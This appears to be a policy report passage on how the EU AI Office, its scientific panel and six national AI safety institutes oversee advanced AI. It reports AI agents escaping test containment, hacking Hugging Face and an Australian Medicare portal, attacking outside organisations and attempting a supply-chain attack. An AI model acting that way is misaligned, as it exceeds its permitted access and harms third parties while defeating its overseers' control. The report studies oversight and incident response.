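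## The European Union: an office with legal powers

The European Union can make a developer hand over a model for testing, which neither the UK nor the United States can do. Its 2024 AI Act gives this power to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission uses it through the AI Office, a central AI risk unit that also enforces the Act. The enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, just after OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems.

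### An office inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission's digital department, not a separate agency. The decision that set it up also makes it subject to that department's yearly management plan (European Commission, 2024). The politician responsible for the office is Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology.

The office has six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. The AI Safety unit studies the risks of advanced models and how to test for them, while the Regulation and Compliance unit handles investigations and penalties. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit has over 40 of the office's 140 or more staff, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). AISI has a larger team of testers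 but far weaker legal powers.

Much of the rest of the AI Office promotes AI, for instance in robotics, health and industry. AISI faces the same conflict of aims in the Cabinet Office. The EU is better protected because developers' duties are in an Act that the Commission cannot change alone. The Commission could rename or break up the AI Office, as the UK did with DSIT, but the Commission would still have the powers and someone would still have to use them.

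### From a number of operations to a set of duties

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations in total. A standard estimate of the amount is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

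Developers plan their computing long in advance, so they usually know that a model will pass the computing threshold before they finish training it. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. They can argue that the model is safe enough not to need the label, and the Commission can apply the label to a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users.

The developer of such a model then has to test it, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, gives more detail. Under the code, a company has to decide who oversees, owns and monitors each systemic risk, and who checks that the others are doing their jobs, according to the European Commission's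 *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The EU therefore requires risk owners inside the company, where people can change the model, while the UK looks for them among government departments.

The reporting duty might not cover an agent that escaped but did nothing harmful. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cyber security breaches and sets a five-day deadline for first reporting them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

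### What the Commission can order

| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | To check whether a developer is complying |
| Evaluate a model | When the information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Require new safeguards | When an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When this is necessary and appropriate |
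| Keep a model off the market for the time being | When there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act |
| Fine the developer | For a deliberate or negligent breach: up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access for an evaluation to include the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the computers that host it, and to match what the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers did, which stops the company from learning the tests and training its next model to pass them. But this also removes a safety check, because the Commission's testers would have to notice by themselves if agents attacked outsiders during a test, as they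 did in one of AISI's.

The AI Office is still working out how to use this power. In November 2026 it was asking outside experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of the riskiest models, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

### The qualified alert

The Act also provides for a formal warning, called a qualified alert, which only a scientific panel of outside experts can issue. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for two years. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could compromise their independence.

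The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground might apply if a developer failed to notify the Commission. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the whole panel must approve it (31 votes when every seat is filled). The alert must give the facts, the reasons and a contact at the developer.

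The AI Office then has two weeks to decide what to do, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). It can demand information, evaluate the model or require the developer to act, after informing the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. Otherwise it must close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, so a request for more information delays the deadline.

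An alert therefore requires a decision but not action. In the Act's preamble, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (European Commission's *Recital 163*), but under the binding text the Commission "may" use its powers. The office must give the panel reasons if it refuses to request information from a developer on the panel's behalf, but the 2025 rules don't require it to give reasons for closing an alert. Even so, the UK has no comparable deadline for responding to AISI's findings.

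The panel may find it hard to build a case for an alert. If a third of its members agree, it can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. But only the member leading the task (the rapporteur) and the appointed contributors may read them, normally three people in all, so most of those voting on an alert would have to trust their colleagues' account. The Commission also pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so work on an alert that the office did not request would be unpaid.

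There is no public sign that the panel had issued an alert by early December 2026. The Commission's accounts of its meetings on 9 October and 23 November do not mention one, although both meetings dealt with loss of control. The panel instead contributed questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. An alert about OpenAI's incident would have added little, because the company had already told the office about it. An alert would be more useful for a danger the office had missed, such as a small model that is unusually good at cyber attacks.

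### National authorities and sector law

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most products and services built with those models. With some exceptions, the office can also supervise a product if the same company makes the underlying model.

An AI tool that reads medical scans, for example, has to comply with the EU's medical device law. An inspection body certifies the riskier devices before sale, and national authorities can take an unsafe one off the market. The AI Act adds its own requirements for such "high-risk" uses, including good training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses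 such as recruitment and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

Until then, the Commission can question the developer of a model that a hospital tool depends on, but the national authority can use only the older device law against the tool's manufacturer. Member states were also still appointing the authorities that will enforce the Act, according to their reports at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November (European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026)). Those authorities can ask the scientific panel for help, which should matter most to small countries with few specialists, though the AI Office decides whether a request is justified.

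The arrangement partly solves a problem in the UK, where a model can be flawed but no sector regulator has power over its developer. In the EU, companies that build on a model can complain about it to the AI Office through a dedicated channel. The office also has tools for whistleblowers and for complaints from others, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the office could order a remedy only if the developer had broken one of its duties or the model posed a systemic risk, and a model that handled unfamiliar names badly might not meet either condition.

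### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The requests covered general compliance, with extra questions for the developers of systemic-risk models. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, supervision until then had been "very cooperative".

The AI Office's inquiry into the escaped agents was more pointed. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and one of Anthropic's Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies gave the office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether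 any had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The demand for every instance is the clearest example of what legal powers add. A company that cooperates voluntarily can choose which incidents to describe and how fully, but one that answers a formal request incompletely risks a fine, even if nobody would otherwise have heard of the missing incident. AISI can ask the same question but cannot punish a misleading answer.

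On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening an investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. Before finding one, it would have to send the companies its preliminary findings and give them at least 21 days to respond. A fine could therefore come only well after the incidents, but the Commission can restrict a dangerous model much sooner.

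### The research exemption

The companies' best defence may be that the Act did not apply. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers told Euronews that the exemption covers testing. The exemption makes sense because researchers need room to experiment with models before selling them. A company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover is also entitled to know in advance what the law covers.

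The case for the Commission, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg, is that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this some support, because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. It also requires them to notify the Commission of a large model before they have finished training it, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release.

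Much may depend on which models the agents were using. If a model was already on sale in the EU, the exemption for models not yet on the market seems unlikely to cover it, even if the company was using it in a test. If the model was unreleased but went on sale later, the Commission could argue that the company should have dealt with the risks of developing it. The Commission's case would be weakest for a model that the company never meant to sell. Virkkunen insisted in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), though she would be expected to defend the rules she enforces. If either company is fined, the EU's courts will probably have the last word.

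### What legal powers cost

The AI Office's legal powers could make developers more guarded with it, because it could use what they tell it as evidence. It is too early to tell whether this has happened. Some cooperation has continued. In spring 2026, for example, when the Act was in force and its enforcement powers were about to begin, Anthropic offered the EU's cyber security agency access to Mythos.

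An investigator with legal powers can also be less open than one without them. The Commission has to protect the business secrets it obtains in proceedings, and anything it publishes early could give a company grounds to challenge its decision. AISI published its investigation of Mythos 5's attempted supply-chain attack in October, so other governments and developers could learn from it at once. The EU had not yet published any findings from its inquiry.

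The law also becomes outdated as AI develops. Suppose that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. After three years, matching a model that once needed 10²⁵ calculations would take about 3.7 × 10²³, far below the threshold. The Commission can lower the threshold without a new Act, and it can designate smaller models one by one. But it would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to change the research exemption or the definition of a serious incident. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, which was fast for the EU but slow compared with the progress of AI models.

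The more serious limit is that the Commission's strongest sanctions concern access to the EU market. It can stop a company from selling a model to Europeans, but would struggle to stop the company from running that model in its own offices in California. Agents running on a model the company never sold could still escape and attack a hospital in Lyon.

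## Institutes in Canada, Australia, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Canada, Australia, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have each set up a national institute to study the safety of advanced AI. None of the six can order a developer to hand over a model or stop using one. How much an institute helps its country prepare for AI risks therefore depends heavily on which part of government hosts it and who has to act on its findings.

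The six governments chose three designs. Canada and Australia put their institutes inside industry ministries. France linked several existing public bodies under the direction of the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry. Japan, South Korea and Singapore gave the work to technical organisations outside the ministries. Japan chose a public technology agency, South Korea a state research institute and Singapore a university.

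| Country | Mandate | Host | Legal basis | Link to regulators | Part in national risk or emergency planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Research the risks of advanced AI so that governments can act on them | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None of its own | Advice through the ministry | No known role, though the host's minister must plan for risks in the ministry's field |
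| Australia | Test models, support regulators and help shape international rules | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None of its own | Technical advice; the government plans a separate AI regulator | Took part in the 2026 review of readiness for AI-driven cyber incidents |
| France | Study national security risks, test models and support regulation | A network with no single host | None of its own | One member provides data scientists to regulators | No known role of its own, but the secretariat that steers it coordinates crisis plans |
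| Japan | Develop ways to evaluate AI safety | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None of its own; a 2025 law created the AI headquarters | Ministries that regulate AI's users help steer it | Security and cyber officials help steer it; no known emergency role |
| South Korea | Analyse risks, develop tests and help developers meet safety duties | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Basic Act | Supports the science ministry, which enforces the Act | No known role, but the Act makes developers of the largest models prepare for incidents |
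| Singapore | Research and test AI safety | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | None of its own | Works with the government's media and technology regulator | No known role; separate units near the prime minister do foresight |

### Canada: research inside the industry ministry

The Canadian government launched its institute, Canadian CAISI, in November 2024. The industry ministry, ISED, leads it. The institute studies synthetic content used for impersonation and fraud, and systems that could be dangerous or hinder human oversight, according to ISED's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. A dedicated office in the ministry oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

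Much of the research takes place outside that office. Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* describes two streams. In one, the research organisation CIFAR funds studies led by Canadian and foreign experts. In the other, the government directs the projects and can draw on its own laboratories at the National Research Council. One early CIFAR project aims to help courts recognise evidence faked with AI, which is useful preparation for a harm that builds gradually.

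This design is sensible for a country with many leading AI scientists and a modest budget, but it is less suited to handling urgent warnings. Professors on two-year grants are not normally on call to respond if a developer reports that its agents have escaped.

Public Safety Canada, a different department, coordinates national emergency planning. Its first National Risk Profile, published in 2023, focused on earthquakes, wildfires and floods. However, the Emergency Management Act of 2007 requires every minister to identify the risks in their area of responsibility, prepare plans for them and hold exercises. British lead departments have no comparable general statutory duty. Canada's industry minister arguably has to meet this requirement for AI, and has an institute in the same ministry to help. There is no public sign that Canada has used the Act this way, but it could do so without new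 legislation.

Domestic critics mostly complain that the institute has no AI law to support it. A federal bill to regulate high-impact AI systems lapsed in January 2025, two months after the institute launched. The institute therefore began work with no way to make developers cooperate, and the government it advises had few powers designed for AI.

An institute's place in an industry ministry also affects how ministers justify it. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for Evan Solomon, the minister for AI and digital innovation, describes safety as "critical to building public trust" in AI. In *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton, Australia's assistant technology minister, calls safety "the enabler" of the AI opportunity. DSIT and British MPs have made the same argument, but it gives an industry ministry little reason to act on a danger that customers can't see, such as an unreleased model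 that misbehaves inside its developer's network.

### Australia: from existing regulators to a new one

The Australian government abandoned plans for ten mandatory guardrails on AI in 2025, and it scrapped a promised advisory body after spending almost A$200,000 on searching for members, according to Region (2026). It announced a safety institute instead in November 2025.

*AI safety science*, from Australia's AI Safety Institute, says the institute has its own technical specialists and works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency. The institute passes its findings to regulators, and the separate National AI Centre turns them into guidance for businesses. Charlton said in July 2026 that the institute had begun testing frontier models with partners in its first month of operation.

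Its most useful project for emergency planners may be its work with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, on what happens when many AI agents interact. Charlton compared the problem to traffic, where every driver can follow the rules and still end up in gridlock. The two institutes are developing a framework for risks that no single company causes or can see, including false or malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another. A sector regulator would struggle to find such risks because it inspects one organisation at a time.

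In the same speech, Charlton defended leaving the rules to existing regulators for consumer law, medicines, workplaces and online safety, arguing that they already understood their sectors and would produce rules faster. That month the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, created an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate national standards. According to Computer Weekly, he said the government had until then responded to AI issue by issue and sector by sector. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, gives most space to the power and water used by data centres and to protection for artists, so the office was not set up as an emergency unit.

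The government changed course after learning that an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it had tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency before hacking the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released to Parliament.

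| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
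| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator learn of it | 92 |

The news took 92 days to reach the centre of government. For the first 54, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, and only better monitoring by the company could have shortened that period. After making an internal record, OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. A legal deadline for reporting could have removed most of that delay. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox, and the news took nine more days to reach the centre of government. An emergency contact could have removed most of those nine days.

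Australia's AI Safety Institute had been testing models and studying agents for months, but it heard about the country's first incident of this kind at the same time as the prime minister's staff. OpenAI was not required to notify the institute, and Services Australia treated the email as an ordinary software flaw. The organisations failed to pass on information, which better testing would not have prevented.

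Albanese ordered a rapid review, which his department (PM&C) led with the institute, the cyber coordinator, the Signals Directorate and Services Australia. According to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the review covered who should report what and when, who does what during an incident, how warnings move up through government, and whether current offences and penalties are enough. It was unclear whether the break-in had violated any Australian law, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026).

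On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider mandatory reporting of AI cyber incidents and of misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what the developer intended. Albanese went further and announced a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. Frontier companies operating in Australia will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents rapidly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The requirement for security controls during development is the most likely to shorten those first 54 days.

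Ministers plan to legislate in 2027, so none of this is in force yet. If the legislation passes, Australia will test the claim by Jonathan Reynolds, the UK's Business Secretary, that no country could impose such duties alone. Australia is a smaller market than Britain, and developers could threaten to release their best models there late or not at all. If they stay in Australia, British ministers will find it much harder to use that argument.

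Australia still plans for AI emergencies mainly through cyber security. The National Cyber Security Coordinator coordinates the response to major cyber incidents. *Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia* (Mills, 2026) reports that the government's 2026 review of risks to critical infrastructure calls AI a "dominant threat multiplier". Like the UK's register, the review presents AI mainly as something that makes other threats worse. The Medicare case does not fit this description well, because no criminal was using the agent.

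The main criticism of the institute is that it is too small for its job. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, asks whether its funding is enough to cover immediate harms such as scams and deepfakes as well as frontier risks. She reports that a much larger budget had strong support at the forum where Charlton spoke. The rapid review's weakness is that, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government published the recommendations but not the findings. Outsiders could not see what problems the review had found until the emails came out two weeks later, and only because a senator asked for them.

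### France: a network steered by the security secretariat

France announced its institute, INESIA, on 31 January 2025, shortly before hosting an AI summit in Paris. INESIA is a network of four existing bodies. ANSSI is the national cyber security agency, Inria is the national research institute for computer science, and the LNE is the national laboratory for measurement and testing. The fourth, PEReN, is a government team of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms.

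The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, steers the network together with the economy ministry's directorate for business. The government chose not to create a new legal entity. It had less need for one than Australia or Canada, because EU law already places duties on developers and the AI Office in Brussels enforces them.

The choice of the SGDSN matters most for emergencies. It coordinates the state's crisis plans, including the Piranet plan for a major cyber attack, and ANSSI reports to it. If INESIA's researchers found that a new model could break into well-defended networks, the SGDSN, which steers their work, could brief the prime minister, alert the cyber responders and revise the crisis plan. In Canada the same finding would start in the industry ministry, whose officials would have to persuade another department to act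 on it. At least on paper, France has the shortest route of the six countries from a test result to an emergency plan.

ANSSI also helped to run a cyber crisis exercise built around AI during the Paris summit in February 2025. An exercise on attacks against AI systems makes organisations work out whom to call, though it is not a rehearsal for AI agents that nobody controls.

French advocates of AI safety worry most about resources. The network depends on people whose own organisations have other priorities, and ANSSI's experts will be busiest with ordinary cyber attacks when they are most likely to be needed for an AI incident. Joint steering could also be a problem if INESIA found a serious flaw in a French model. The economy ministry wants French AI companies such as Mistral to succeed, so the two organisations steering INESIA might disagree about how prominently to publicise the flaw.

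### Japan: a technical agency below, all the ministers above

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, about three and a half months after the British and American governments announced theirs. Its host is the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry that also receives reports of software flaws. Officials from about a dozen ministries and agencies help steer the institute, including some responsible for national security and cyber security.

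In September 2024 the institute published a guide to red teaming, which means testing an AI system by attacking it as an enemy would. The guide covers the whole process, from choosing the attackers and planning scenarios to fixing the weaknesses they find. A hospital or a bank can use it without access to any unreleased model. The institute has concentrated on such methods and standards, whereas AISI is best known for its own tests of frontier models.

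In Japan, political authority comes from the AI Strategic Headquarters rather than the institute. An AI law that took full effect in September 2025 created the headquarters, which the prime minister leads and every minister belongs to. It drafted a national AI plan that the cabinet adopted that December. The UK's AI Cabinet Committee has a similar purpose but dates only from November 2026, and a future prime minister could dissolve it without a vote, whereas dissolving Japan's headquarters would require a change in the law.

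Like the British committee, the headquarters has the weakness that it is supposed to promote AI as well as manage the risks. The law's full title refers to promoting the development and use of the technology. The law lets the government investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then give guidance and advice to the companies involved, but it contains no penalties, which is the main criticism of it in Japan. Supporters reply that existing criminal and sector laws still apply and that Japan has been slow to adopt AI. This is a reasonable defence for ordinary uses, but a weak one for an unreleased model, which no sector law covers.

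### South Korea: an institute named in law

Of the six countries, only South Korea has an institute with a basis in an AI law. The government opened it in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute to analyse risks, study evaluation methods, cooperate internationally and support the Act's safety duties. The Act does not require the minister to do so, and a minister could let the institute decline without breaking the law. But it gives the institute a defined purpose that the government could not change by press release, which the UK's AISI lacks.

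The Act also provides a way to act on the institute's findings. Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct a breach. Because the ministry holds these powers and the institute supplies expertise, companies can talk to the testers without dealing directly with an enforcer.

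These duties apply to few models, because they start at 10²⁶ calculations in training, ten times the EU's threshold, and a model must also meet other conditions. By the same estimate as in the EU (6 × parameters × tokens), a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is nine times the EU's threshold but just below South Korea's. The highest fine under the Act is 30 million won, roughly US$20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Such a fine is negligible for a large developer, so the Act will work mainly through its orders and the embarrassment of breaking them.

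In South Korea, start-ups complain that the Act's duties are unclear and costly for small companies. Civil society groups complain that it does too little for people harmed by AI, because it focuses on the organisations that buy and use the systems. The start-ups' objection has little to do with frontier risk, since no start-up is likely to train a model above the threshold. The civil society objection matters more for preparation, because people harmed by AI can alert the government to problems if they have a way to complain.

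The institute has contributed to international tests of AI agents but has no known role in the national emergency system. The Act requires companies to have incident plans. If an agent escaped from a developer in Seoul, the developer should therefore have a plan, but that plan would not determine which ministry leads the response or who warns the hospitals.

### Singapore: testing at a university, foresight near the prime minister

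In May 2024 Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The centre already did research on privacy and trustworthy technology, so the government could start with experienced staff. The institute works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms and media and writes voluntary guidance on AI. Other bodies, such as the financial regulator, supervise AI in their own sectors.

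Singapore's institute is best known for leading an exercise in which testers from nine governments checked two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and also varied with the kind of harm. This matters for preparation in Singapore, which has four official languages, because officials who test a model only in English could miss that it is easy to misuse in Malay or Tamil.

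Foresight is a separate job, and Singapore has done it near the centre of government for longer than any of the other countries. After the 2003 SARS outbreak, the government started the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme, which searches large amounts of information for early signs of strategic surprises. The programme grew out of the national security secretariat in the Prime Minister's Office. The Centre for Strategic Futures, set up in 2009 and later moved into the same office, writes scenarios and trains officials to question their assumptions. Both cover every kind of risk, which should make it easier to see how an AI failure might combine with another crisis, such as one in shipping.

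The separation is a drawback because foresight officials can only imagine a rogue AI agent, while the university researchers who can test one do not brief the ministers who manage a crisis. There is no public information on whether the two groups talk regularly. The separation may matter less in a small state, where a handful of senior officials know one another, but contact that depends on personal relationships can end when someone changes jobs.

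Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, which is the usual objection to its approach. Companies have good commercial reasons to follow them, since the government is an important customer and an influential regulator. A foreign developer with few staff in Singapore has less reason to do so, and the institute cannot make it report an incident.

### Which differences matter

The organisation that hosts an institute affects what it does well. Canada's and Singapore's institutes draw on university research and can publish freely, while France's network has the closest links to the people who would manage an emergency. Japan and South Korea separate technical work from political authority but connect the two by law, Japan through the headquarters and South Korea through the safety duties.

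None of the six countries had published a national plan for loss of control of AI. Australia has come closest to learning what such a plan would need, because it had an incident. Its experience suggests that where an institute is hosted matters less than the rules on who must alert whom. Even an institute in the prime minister's department would have heard nothing while OpenAI's email sat in a public inbox.

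### What the international network shares

All six countries belong to a network of institutes, along with the UK, the US, the EU and Kenya. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The network mainly shares methods. After the test in ten languages, members tested AI agents together. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cyber security. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in ranking the models, because small choices can change the result. In the language exercise, for example, AI systems that marked the answers sometimes disagreed with human markers, so an institute that relied on automatic marking alone might have passed a model that people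 would have failed.

Sharing the work of testing saves small institutes a great deal of effort. If nine institutes each translated and checked a test in one language and pooled the results, each would do a ninth of the work and get all nine translations. They could also compare scores, which is impossible when every country designs its own test.

Some members cooperate more closely through bilateral agreements. According to Charlton, Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes in May 2026 that cover testing methods, expertise and intelligence on the risks of advanced systems. Intelligence is the most valuable of the three in an emergency and the hardest to share among ten members with different alliances and secrecy laws.

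Neither the network nor the agreements helped Australia in September. When the agent broke into the Medicare portal in June, Australia had belonged to the network for over a year and a half and had signed an agreement with the UK in May. No partner could have warned Australia, because OpenAI had not noticed the break-in. Once OpenAI knew, it did not have to report it to the network, which has no power over developers.

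A country that relies on its partners' tests is also affected when those partners cannot get access to models. The British and American institutes have the best access. When the White House asked developers to withhold models from AISI in September 2026, any government that depended on AISI's results would also have had to wait. The American centre is also an uncertain partner for a country planning new rules, as Australia is, because it has a duty to resist burdensome foreign regulation.

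Above all, a country needs its own specialists to interpret shared results. If AISI told every member that a model could take over a hardened company network, a country without such specialists would not know which of its power companies used similar software, how quickly they could fix it, or whether a test done with no defenders present applied to them. It would also need an official whose calls those companies would take seriously. No foreign partner can supply the few engineers, up-to-date contact list and duty officer this work requires, but they would cost far less than an institute like AISI.
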